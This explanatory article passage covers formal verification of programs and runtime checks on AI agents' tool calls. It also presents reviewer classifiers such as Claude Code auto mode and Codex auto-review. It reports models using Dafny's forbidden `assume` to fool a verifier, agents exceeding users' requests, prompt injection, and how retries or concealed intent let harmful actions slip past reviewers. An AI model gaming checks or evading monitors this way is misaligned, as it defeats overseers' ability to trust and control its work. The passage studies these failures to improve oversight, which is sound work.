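A proof can cover every $n$ at once. We assume for now that integers have no size limit, as in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification. The specification has a precondition, $n \ge 0$, which every caller must guarantee, and a postcondition, $2 \cdot \text{result} = n(n+1)$, which the function must then satisfy. The postcondition is the formula $n(n+1)/2$, rearranged to avoid division.

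The loop is the hard part, because it can run any number of times and the verifier can't follow every possible run. The author of the program therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass through it. Writing $r$ for `result`, the invariant here is

$$0 \le i \le n \quad\text{and}\quad 2r = i(i+1)$$

In other words, $r$ always holds the sum of the numbers up to $i$. From the code and these annotations, the verifier generates three conditions that contain no loop. The invariant must hold at the start, when $i$ and $r$ are both 0:

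$$n \ge 0 \;\Longrightarrow\; 0 \le 0 \le n \;\text{ and }\; 2 \cdot 0 = 0 \cdot 1$$

If the invariant holds and the loop continues, it must still hold after one more pass, which changes $i$ to $i+1$ and $r$ to $r+i+1$:

$$0 \le i \le n,\;\; 2r = i(i+1),\;\; i < n \;\Longrightarrow\; 0 \le i+1 \le n \;\text{ and }\; 2(r+i+1) = (i+1)(i+2)$$

And if the invariant holds when the loop stops, the postcondition must follow:

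$$0 \le i \le n,\;\; 2r = i(i+1),\;\; i \ge n \;\Longrightarrow\; 2r = n(n+1)$$

The first condition is obvious. In the second, the left side of the equation is $i(i+1) + 2(i+1)$, which equals $(i+1)(i+2)$. In the third, $i$ is both at most $n$ and at least $n$, so it equals $n$.

An SMT solver can do this algebra without a person. As in LogicTrack, it looks for values that satisfy the assumptions but not the conclusion. If there are none, the condition holds for every $n$. The verifier also needs evidence that the loop ends, since a function that never returns can't violate its postcondition. Here the loop ends because $n - i$ falls by 1 on each pass and can't go below zero.

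The second condition fails for the faulty version that adds `i` before increasing it. The solver can return $n = 1$, $i = 0$ and $r = 0$ as a counterexample. After one pass, $r$ is still 0 when it should be 1.

The solver can return a counterexample even when the code is correct, if the invariant is too weak to prove it. If the author leaves $i \le n$ out of the invariant, for example, the third condition fails, and the solver can return $n = 0$, $i = 1$ and $r = 1$. The program never reaches that state, because the loop doesn't run when $n = 0$. The solver may also run out of time or return "unknown", because no procedure can decide every formula that involves integer multiplication. A failed proof therefore calls for a change to the code, the annotations or both, and a later section covers how models make such repairs.

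In Java, the verifier has to add a condition that no addition exceeds 2,147,483,647. The solver finds the violation at $i = 65{,}535$, where $r$ is 2,147,450,880 and the next addition overflows. The author can store the result in a 64-bit integer or strengthen the precondition to $0 \le n \le 65{,}535$. The second option makes the proof succeed without changing the function, but every caller must then respect the limit.

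### The same algorithms in three languages

Inventing invariants is much harder for real algorithms than for a sum. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ALGOVERI*, measured how well language models do it on 77 textbook algorithms, including sorting, balanced search trees and finding paths in graphs. The model receives a description and a formal specification, and has to write both the program and whatever annotations or proofs the verifier needs. Each task has equivalent specifications in three languages:

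- Dafny has unbounded integers and manages memory automatically, and sends its conditions to an SMT solver.
- Verus also relies on an SMT solver, but it verifies programs in Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. The model has to deal with fixed-size integers and Rust's strict rules about memory.
- In Lean, the model must construct the proof itself, step by step. A function's type in Lean can include a statement about its result, so type checking, which established so little about `total` in Java, can amount to a full proof.

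Experts in formal methods wrote and reviewed the specifications. For some of the hardest tasks, they also checked that dropping any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. For example, a specification for sorting must require the output to be a rearrangement of the input, or a program could return any sorted list.

A verified program may still use the wrong algorithm. Bubble sort and merge sort meet the same specification, although merge sort is far faster on long lists. Zhao and colleagues therefore had an LLM judge compare each verified program with the algorithm in the description. Each cell in the table gives the share of tasks on which the verifier accepted the program, then the share on which the judge also accepted it.

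| Model and number of repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 | 55.8% / 40.3% | 26.0% / 24.7% | 9.1% / 7.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 8 | 49.4% / 42.9% | 14.3% / 11.7% | 23.4% / 11.7% |
| GPT-5 mini, 15 | 41.6% / 30.5% | 7.8% / 6.5% | 5.2% / 5.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 15 | 21.0% / 13.5% | 7.7% / 7.0% | 12.6% / 7.0% |

For Gemini 3 Flash, the second figures correspond to 31 of the 77 tasks in Dafny, 19 in Verus and 6 in Lean. The order of the languages varies by model. Lean accepted more of GPT-5.3 Codex's programs than Verus did, but the judge rejected half of the programs Lean accepted.

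Some of the rejected programs implemented a simpler algorithm than the description called for. Others got around the verifier with Dafny's `assume` statement, which makes the verifier treat a claim as true without proof. If the claim is a contradiction, the verifier will accept any postcondition. The instructions had forbidden this. A later section discusses such behaviour.

Zhao and colleagues also classified Gemini 3 Flash's errors over the 15 rounds. In Dafny, the model fixed most of its syntax and type errors within the first few rounds, and nearly all later failures were conditions that the solver couldn't prove. It could then spend its remaining rounds on invariants and other parts of the logic. In Verus, syntax and type errors persisted to the end. Verus may require a program to convert a machine integer explicitly into a mathematical one before an annotation can refer to it, and without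 the conversion, verification fails even if the reasoning is sound. In Lean, the model often cited nonexistent lemmas and often failed to apply real ones correctly.

In all three languages, the models did worst on advanced data structures and graph algorithms, where correctness depends on a property of the whole structure. A red-black tree, for example, is a search tree that keeps itself balanced. Proving that one local rearrangement preserves the order of its entries is fairly easy, but proving that a complete insertion leaves the entire tree balanced is much harder.

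Dafny has a higher success rate, but its users must trust more software. If the SMT solver wrongly reports that a condition holds, the verifier accepts a faulty program, and researchers have found such bugs in major solvers. Lean's proofs only have to pass a small core program, its kernel. Solver-based proofs can also be fragile. Leonardo de Moura, who created the SMT solver Z3, started Lean in 2013. According to a presentation from Lean (2026), Z3 had helped Microsoft catch thousands of defects, but minor edits to the code broke proofs about whole programs.

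Gemini 3 Flash came out in December 2025, so these scores are from an early stage. Ten months later, a newer model was producing proofs about widely used software.

### What Claude proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that would previously have taken experts years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if it crashes. For example, the test for an image library might pass each input to the decoder as though it were an image file.

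The project based its specifications on these tests. A fuzz test passes if the program doesn't crash on the inputs the fuzzer tries. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes, the team extended this to a claim that the program exits normally on every input under 64 MB, with no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so no fuzzer could try them all. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 of these test programs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean, checked them. The work took a few weeks.

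The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average roughly 750,000 lines per test program. As with a complete proof in Lean, people don't need to read the proofs, only the 239 specifications and the model of the computer that the proofs rely on. The proofs are about the machine code rather than the source code, so if the compiler introduced a memory error, the proof would fail.

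Attempts to prove these properties exposed bugs that years of testing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several, including a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, a combination that a fuzzer is unlikely to try. Claude patched bugs that it found and wrote new proofs for the corrected code, so in those cases the guarantee applies to the patched version, not the one users may already have installed.

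The guarantee is also limited to the library functions that the test programs call. It assumes that the program is single-threaded, has a fixed amount of memory, and runs on RISC-V, a processor design that few phones or servers use. Code compiled for another processor would need its own proof. The guarantee also relies on a simplified model of the Linux operating system. Claude failed to prove some of the properties it attempted, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for those properties, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes.

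More fundamentally, the proofs don't establish that the libraries produce correct output. An image decoder that turned every photograph upside down could satisfy the theorem, because it would still exit normally. This would be a logic bug, which means the software breaks a rule about what it is meant to do. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results. The benchmark contained 21 bugs that developers had since fixed in projects such as the database SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 received the unpatched code and had to produce an input on which the patched and unpatched versions behaved differently.

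With only the source code available, code review by an agent found 11 of the 21 bugs, and writing informal proofs of correctness found 8. Neither fuzzing nor symbolic execution, which uses a solver to work out which inputs lead down each path through a program, found any. When the researchers supplied the rule that each bug violated, code review found 20, informal proofs found all 21, and fuzzing found one. The improvement suggests that the main difficulty was working out what the software was supposed to do. But the supplied rule also told the model where to look, and a developer who doesn't yet know about a bug can't give such a precise hint.

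Memory may have helped models find some of the older bugs. Without seeing the code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled 8 to 10 of the 10 bugs disclosed through 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Memory can't explain all of the results, though, because a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, reviewed the code and found 5 of the 9 bugs that no model had recalled.

Metz reports in *Cyber Defence* that startups and AI labs now hope to verify the world's software in Lean, but that someone must first specify how each application should behave. Writing that specification is daunting for a web browser but much easier for a one-line rule.

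### Access rules with every case covered

Companies use short rules to decide which requests a computer system should accept, and AI agents now write and revise many of these rules. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduces a verifier that translates rules written in the Common Expression Language (CEL) into constraints and passes them to the Z3 solver. CEL has no general-purpose loops, so verification doesn't require loop invariants and avoids much of the work that models failed at in AlgoVeri.

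In Google's simplest example, an engineer assumes that every request uses either a low port number or a high one. (A port number identifies the service on a computer that a request is for.) The engineer writes

```
request.port > 1024 || request.port <= 80
```

where `||` means "or". Tests with ports 22, 80 and 8080 would all pass. To find out whether the condition is always true, the verifier has the solver look for a port that makes both halves false, which means one above 80 but no higher than 1024. It reports a violation and gives port 81 as the counterexample.

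The verifier can also compare two versions of a rule, with the old version serving as the specification for the new one. Suppose a rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production, and an agent shortens it to

```
is_prod && port == 80 || port == 443
```

CEL applies `&&` ("and") before "or". The new rule therefore allows port 443 whether or not the request is in production. The verifier finds this case, and adding parentheses around the two port conditions fixes it. A comparison like this needs no separate statement of what the rule is for, but any mistake in the old rule will survive in the new one.

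For longer policies, a developer can write down an assumption and a conclusion that must follow from it. Google's example is a policy for admitting programs to a computer cluster. The developer assumes that a request has no approval and doesn't come from an administrator, and asserts that the policy must then refuse it. The verifier reports a violation, because the policy's first rule admits any program with special privileges into production without checking for approval. A reviewer reading the rules one at a time could easily miss this, since the second rule does require approval or an administrator.

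The verifier returns a third verdict, "inconclusive", when a possible problem depends on a custom function whose behaviour it can't model. According to Google, every violation it reports is therefore real and reproducible. For nested data, such as lists inside lists, developers set a limit on how deeply the verifier searches, so a pass depends partly on that limit.

### Patches without a full specification

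Coding agents more often work on large programs that have no formal specification. They usually start from a bug report in ordinary language and write a patch, a set of changes to the existing code. A model can check the patch against the report, but if it misunderstood the report when writing the patch, it may make the same mistake when checking it.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework*, describe a system called RETRACE that tries to avoid this by hiding information from the model. It has three stages:

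1. The model reads the bug report and the agent's exploration of the code, but not the patch. It reconstructs the evidence the agent found, the reasoning from that evidence, and the repair that the reasoning supports.
2. Working from the patch and the trace of how the agent produced it, but without the report, the model describes the problem that the patch appears to solve. It then compares this description with the original report and labels the two as the same, partly the same or different.
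3. The model compares the actual patch with the repair from the first stage. It either submits the patch or tells the agent whether to revise the code, the reasoning or both.

Suppose someone reports that an online shop refuses refunds on day 30, although its rules allow them. The agent traces the problem to the web page, which hides the refund button, and to the server, which rejects the request. Its patch changes only the web page. Given the patch without the report, the model would describe the problem as a missing button, which matches only part of the complaint. The repair the agent worked out in its reasoning also includes the server, so the error is in the patch rather than the diagnosis, and the agent can go back and complete the patch.

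Li and colleagues evaluated RETRACE on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. A patch counts as successful if it passes the project's tests, which RETRACE doesn't use for its own checks. With GPT-5 mini in a simple agent program, RETRACE raised the success rate from 56.2% to 63.2%. With MiniMax M2.5, the rate rose from 75.8% to 79.4%. RETRACE also slightly lowered the average cost per issue, partly because its stages reuse much of the same text.

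Self-Refine, in which the model reviews its patch against the original report up to three times, slightly reduced the number of successful patches for both models. This supports the idea that hiding the report makes the review more useful. The evidence from a second agent program, OpenHands, is weaker. On 120 of the issues, GPT-5 mini solved 45 without a review, 64 with Self-Refine and 68 with RETRACE, so most of the gain was possible without hiding the report.

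Both comparisons seem to contribute. On 120 issues with the simple agent program, GPT-5 mini solved 60 without RETRACE, 68 with only the forward reconstruction, 68 with only the backward one, and 73 with the full system. With each reconstruction alone, it solved six issues that it missed with the other. Li and colleagues ran each configuration only once, so differences of a few issues could be due to chance.

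RETRACE gives no guarantee comparable to a proof. The same model writes the patch, reconstructs the problem and judges whether the descriptions match, so it can make the same mistake at every stage. A vague bug report also leaves little to compare the patch against. After the checks and revisions, 184 of GPT-5 mini's 500 final patches still failed the tests.

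## How can an agent's action be checked before it takes effect?

Tests can catch faulty code in an isolated environment, but a refund goes out as soon as the agent's request reaches the payment system, so the request has to be checked before then. This is possible because a language model only produces text, and when that text is a tool call, ordinary software has to read it and carry it out. A verifier placed between the model and that software can hold the call while checking it, then let it through, block it, have the model replace it, or send it to a person.

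The verifier has to run outside the agent, because an agent that misunderstands a rule will probably also misjudge whether it has followed it. The agent can also be attacked through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them as though they came from its user. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a common arrangement where the agent's calls pass through a gateway that checks each one against policies. These are stored separately from the agent's code, so a security team can change a rule without changing the agent. The gateway protects only against calls that pass through it.

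### Which rules can a monitor enforce?

Security researchers call this kind of component a reference monitor, meaning a trusted program that every security-relevant operation must pass through. The wider practice of checking a running program against a formal specification is called runtime verification. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Fred Schneider worked out the limits of such monitors by describing them as security automata. A security automaton reads a program's run one event at a time, tracks its own state, and stops the run at any event that state doesn't allow.

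The shop's rule is that the agent must confirm a customer's identity before opening an order. An automaton with two states is almost enough to enforce it. The automaton starts in "unconfirmed", moves to "confirmed" when an identity check succeeds, and allows the agent to open an order only in "confirmed". A real monitor would also have to record which customer the agent had confirmed.

A monitor can enforce this rule because any violation happens at a definite moment, and nothing the agent does later can repair it. Such rules are called safety properties. Suppose the shop also requires that every refunded customer eventually receives a confirmation email. The agent could always send the email later, so the rule is never definitely broken while the agent is running. Adding a deadline, such as "within the next five actions", turns this into a rule that a monitor can check. The end of the run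 can also serve as a deadline, but by then the monitor can only report the missing email, since blocking a call won't send it.

### From a written rule to a different call

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a monitor for rules about the order of an agent's actions, and tests it on tau-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a second language model plays the customer. One policy in the benchmark requires the agent to confirm the user's identity, by email address or by name and zip code, before doing anything else. In one task, a customer asks to return a digital camera and gives her order number. The agent, running under DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether actions follow a written policy, opened the order and disclosed its details without first confirming her identity.

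For Agent-C, a developer writes the policy in a small formal language. Before the agent calls the tool that opens an order, it must have looked up the user by email, the lookup must have succeeded, and the user it found must own the order. Agent-C translates this into logic. Leaving out a further condition that the order exists, the formula is

$$\forall t, o:\;\; \text{open}(o, t) \;\Longrightarrow\; \exists\, t' < t:\;\; \text{found}(\text{owner}(o),\, t')$$

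Here $\text{open}(o,t)$ means the agent opens order $o$ at step $t$, and $\text{found}(u,t')$ means an email lookup at step $t'$ returned user $u$. Agent-C reads the order's owner from the shop's database, since the conversation may not contain it. The formula covers only email lookups, so looking up a customer by name and zip code would require a second clause.

Suppose the model's first call is to open Sofia's order. Agent-C provisionally adds the call to the trace and uses the SMT solver Z3 to check whether any continuation of the run could satisfy the rule. Because the call is at step 1, the formula requires a successful lookup before step 1. There was none, and no later event can change that. Z3 therefore finds a contradiction, and Agent-C discards the call before it runs.

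The model must then produce a different call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can back up to where the model began writing the call and make the same choice less likely (a later section covers the theory). With a commercial model, Agent-C has to resubmit the whole prompt. In this example, the acceptable replacement is a lookup by email. Once the lookup returns the order's owner, the formula holds and the original request to open the order passes. If the model runs out of attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that only records an error message for the model to read.

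The table gives results for the model Qwen3-32B on 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Conformance is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policies. Utility is the share in which it followed them and completed the task. AgentSpec is another rule-based system, which checks its rules when the agent proposes particular actions.

| Guardrail | Retail: conformance / utility | Airline: conformance / utility |
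|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% / 25.5% | 35.3% / 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% / 9.6% | 69.4% / 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% / 37.4% | 79.3% / 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% / 53.3% | 100% / 35.8% |

Agent-C's perfect conformance is expected, because it blocks the same violations that the measure counts. On utility, which is more informative, Agent-C was well ahead on the retail tasks but slightly behind AgentSpec on the airline tasks. Even with every policy enforced, the agent failed nearly half of the retail tasks and almost two thirds of the airline tasks, since an agent can follow all the rules and still not do what the customer needs.

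Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less to gain on ordinary retail tasks because it already followed the policies in 93.0% of them without a guardrail. Agent-C raised its utility on these tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%. Agent-C made a larger difference on 17 tasks in which the customer tried to obtain something forbidden, reducing the number of harmful requests the model carried out from 5 to 0. The checks also increased the average duration of an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

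The guarantee covers only the rule as formalized. Another tau-bench policy requires refunds to go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Agent-C's version accepts a payment method that matches the one on the order, or any whose identifier contains "gift_card". This blocked a customer's request to have a credit-card purchase refunded to PayPal. But the condition doesn't require the gift card to belong to the customer, so a refund to a stranger's card would go through unless another rule or the refund tool prevented it.

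### Naming the step that broke the rule

Agent-C reports to the model that a call failed, but in a long run the reason may not be obvious. VIGIL, a monitor built by Li and colleagues, uses the solver's output to identify the offending step. In their example, a pipeline finds moving objects in dashcam video. At step 3, the agent estimates the camera's motion and stores the result, $M$. At step 5, it uses $M$ to separate moving objects from the background. The rules require the agent to validate such a result before using it, but it doesn't. It later validates the finished output, which passes because the format is correct. If the motion estimate is wrong, the car may treat a pedestrian as part of the background.

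VIGIL turns the rule into one condition for each step of the run. For step 5, the condition is

$$\text{uses}(5, M) \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{validates}(1, M) \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; \text{validates}(4, M)$$

VIGIL gives the solver these conditions along with the recorded facts, which show that step 5 uses $M$ and that no earlier step validates it. When constraints conflict, a solver can return an unsatisfiable core, a small set of them that is enough to cause the contradiction. Here the core contains only the condition for step 5. VIGIL can therefore block that step and report that it uses $M$ without validation, so the agent knows to validate $M$ first.

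Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule. VIGIL caught 69 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the 80 acceptable runs. AgentSpec caught 34. Progent, which turns policies into lists of permitted calls, caught 40 but wrongly flagged 47 acceptable runs, because few policies list every safe command. Claude Opus 4.6, used as an LLM judge with access to the whole run, caught 48 and wrongly flagged 5. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL and the judge performed almost equally well. The formal record is most useful when a violation depends on what happened several steps earlier.

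VIGIL's mistakes came from outside the solver. In one run, it missed a violation because the trace contained only the agent's call to a script, not the actions inside the script. The script wrote an unencrypted archive and then deleted the original file, without the integrity check that the policy required between the two. In another run, VIGIL blocked an agent from moving a single appointment. The policy restricted only bulk changes to a calendar, but the language model that translated it into a formal rule had dropped the word "bulk".

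Companies are also starting to use language models to write these rules. In AgentCore, a person can describe a rule in English, and the system translates it into Cedar, a policy language. According to AWS, automated reasoning then flags rules that are too loose, too strict or impossible to satisfy. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* describes another AWS service, now in preview. In Greenlight, a language model drafts rules from a company's procedures, security standards and records of past tool calls. Automated reasoning looks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to access. Before approving a change, staff can see which recorded calls it would have blocked.

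Greenlight denies access to any tool or network destination that the company hasn't approved, so if staff forget to list one, the mistake blocks something useful instead of allowing something dangerous. Automated reasoning can find a contradiction between two refund limits, but it can't determine whether the company meant $100 or $1,000. A language like Cedar also evaluates each request separately, so it would miss the refund split into two $60 payments unless another part of the system supplied the running total.

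### When no one has written the rule

Many requests are too vague to turn into a formal rule. For example, a programmer who tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches" might not want it to delete branches on the shared server, which other people may be using. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists such a deletion among past incidents with its coding agent, Claude Code. To catch such mistakes without constantly interrupting the user, developers have a language model review the agent's actions.

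Anthropic calls its version auto mode. Claude Code can read files without review, and it can also edit files inside the project without review because version control makes those edits easy to inspect. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the results of tool calls, where attackers may have hidden instructions. The classifier's first stage gives a quick yes-or-no answer and tends to block too much. A second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

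In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It let through 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone missed only 6.6% of those 52 but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions, so adding the second stage interrupted users much less often but let more of the unwanted actions through. Because the 17% represents only about nine actions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission.

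When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach instead of a way around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system stops and asks the user.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the scope of the user's permission unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because 36.8% of all the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Among the actions it did review, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that their tasks were very different from Anthropic's ordinary traffic, so the results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure. The results show how much the miss rate depends on how clearly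 users say what they want.

### People who click "approve"

Before auto mode, Claude Code asked the user to approve each risky action. In principle, a person who knows the project should judge better than a classifier, but people stop paying attention when almost every request is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole task.

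Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers who used Claude Code for programming tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

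Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. They knew that someone was assessing them, but not on what. An engineer working on a company's live database might read the prompts more carefully. Still, the setting alone doesn't easily explain the drop over the course of a session.

The results also suggest that adding a tired reviewer to auto mode would help little, since the testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed. People may be more useful reviewing a few important decisions than approving hundreds of small ones, and Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

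Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions where users approved actions themselves and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan.

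### Reviewers at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, an environment that limits which files the agent can change and whether it can use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a second agent that reviews requests to go beyond those limits. This reviewer receives the user's messages, the first agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their results, and the exact request, but not the first agent's hidden reasoning. It has more context than Anthropic's classifier, but that context also gives the first agent, or an attacker whose text appears in a tool result, more opportunity to mislead it.

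Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the use of auto-review at OpenAI with 10,000 Codex actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it asked the user. Without the reviewer, Codex would have interrupted the user 720 times.

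The high approval rate shows that the reviewer is convenient, but it doesn't show that the 713 actions were safe. On artificial tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but 90.2% when the test also included deletions and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say that many of the additional misses weren't serious.

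After a denial, Codex receives the reason and must find a safer alternative or ask the user. Three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, end the current turn. The user can approve a denied action for one retry, but the reviewer may deny it again. Trębacz and colleagues caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions. Anthropic and OpenAI both test their reviewers against deliberate attacks and have found some that get past them.

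Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* applies the same idea to business agents. A gateway intercepts the model's response before the agent can act on it. A language model then checks that the proposed tool call fits the user's request and follows the company's rules, which are written in plain English. Its input also includes the conversation and the available tools. If either check fails, the system removes the call and returns a denial with an explanation, which the agent can pass on to the customer.

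In one of Google's examples, a company forbids automatic refunds above $75, and the system rejects a refund of $89. A formal rule could make that comparison correctly every time. Google's overview gives no error rates. In Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat says the verdicts may vary and recommends a trial period in which the system records them without enforcing them. The service, which is still in preview, doesn't evaluate responses that the model streams piece by piece.

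The user-intent check is more useful because it covers cases no one anticipated. In another example, a finance agent reads a document containing hidden instructions to delete draft forecasts. The company has no rule about deleting drafts, but the system blocks the deletion because the user never asked for it.

### Does the reviewer respond to permission or to danger?

A reviewer can block many harmful actions by distrusting anything that sounds risky. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reviewers pay attention to permission by placing each of 50 operations in four contexts, two where the agent has valid authorization and two where it doesn't. For example, an employee may have delegated the power to issue a refund, or may have delegated it and then withdrawn it. A reviewer that blocks every refund gets half of the refund cases wrong.

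Two of the eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. Qwen3Guard, which detects harmful content, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, presumably because an unauthorized refund reads much like any other refund.

Jing and colleagues also found that blocking can be a sign of malfunction. When they asked the small model Qwen3.5-9B for a structured report on each case, the reviewer blocked all 80 forbidden operations in one run, but 58 of them only because the software couldn't read the model's reply. Only 10 of the 80 authorized operations went through. Forcing the model to use a fixed format raised that to 71, and the reviewer still allowed no forbidden operations in that run.

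An agent's own account of its action can help a reviewer, as long as the system doesn't treat it as permission. In *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) have the agent state the tool, resource, amount and destination in fixed fields, which a server compares with its own records. If the agent says it is refunding $60 but the call contains $120, the server denies the call. If a claim is uncertain or its evidence is incomplete, the call goes to a person. Even when everything matches, the call must still pass the ordinary permission checks. The system rejected all 96 contradictions in scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, which is good evidence that the program applies its rules but little evidence of how often real agents would trigger them.

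### Trying the command on a copy

Reading a tool call may not reveal what it will do. Programmers often run the command `make clean && make` to delete old build files and compile a project again. What `clean` deletes depends on a file in the project. In one example from *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that file makes `clean` delete the source code and its entire history. A reviewer that receives only the command can't distinguish this project from a normal one.

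Wu and colleagues' system, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to allow it. It first saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated environment. It then runs the command with the network off and records which files the command changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request. If the model approves, the changes stay and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

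The researchers tested this with 102 ordinary-looking requests that told the agent to run tools containing hidden harmful behaviour. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks ended in harm, compared with 35.3% to 94.1% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. On SABER, a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, Caper's harm rate was 6.7%, compared with at least 14.8% for the others.

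The method works much better for file deletions than for refunds, because restoring a snapshot cannot return money or unsend an email. With the network off, Caper can report that a program tried to contact an outside server, but not what the program would have done with the reply.

### What rules and judges miss

Rules and judges fail in different ways. A formal monitor applies its rules identically every time, however persuasive the agent or customer is, and it can connect events that are far apart. But it can't catch dangers that no one wrote a rule for or check events missing from its trace, and its rules may mistranslate the policy. A judge can work out that "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history, even if no rule mentions it. But it may also misread the same instruction as permission, as Anthropic's classifier sometimes did,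 and it is more likely than a monitor to overlook a missing step in a long run.

A judge's errors also add up over many actions. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions would be harmful and the judge catches 90% of those. Each action then has a 0.1% chance of being harmful and getting through. If the errors are independent, the chance that none gets through in 1,000 actions is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

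So there is a 63% chance of at least one harmful action in 1,000. With the 17% miss rate that Anthropic reported, that chance would rise to about 82%. Real errors tend to cluster, because an agent that has misunderstood a request may repeat the same mistake, so some runs will have several harmful actions and more will have none than this calculation suggests. At Anthropic's 0.4% rate of wrong refusals, about four in every 1,000 good actions would also be blocked.

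Retries make the problem worse, because each time an agent rewords a blocked command, the judge has another chance to miss it. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. This is a good reason to stop an agent after a few denials, as Claude Code and Codex do. A sound monitor doesn't have this problem for the rules it enforces, because it blocks every violation of them, no matter how many times the agent tries.

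Developers can combine the two, using formal rules for limits they can state exactly and a judge for the rest. If every check must approve an action, fewer harmful actions get through, but each added check can also block legitimate work. Jing and colleagues measured this on 1,215 access requests with known correct answers. On its own, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one request and wrongly denied ten. GPT-OSS Safeguard, added as a second reviewer, blocked the wrongly approved request but also rejected 171 legitimate requests that Qwen had allowed.

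## What can be established from the logs after a run?

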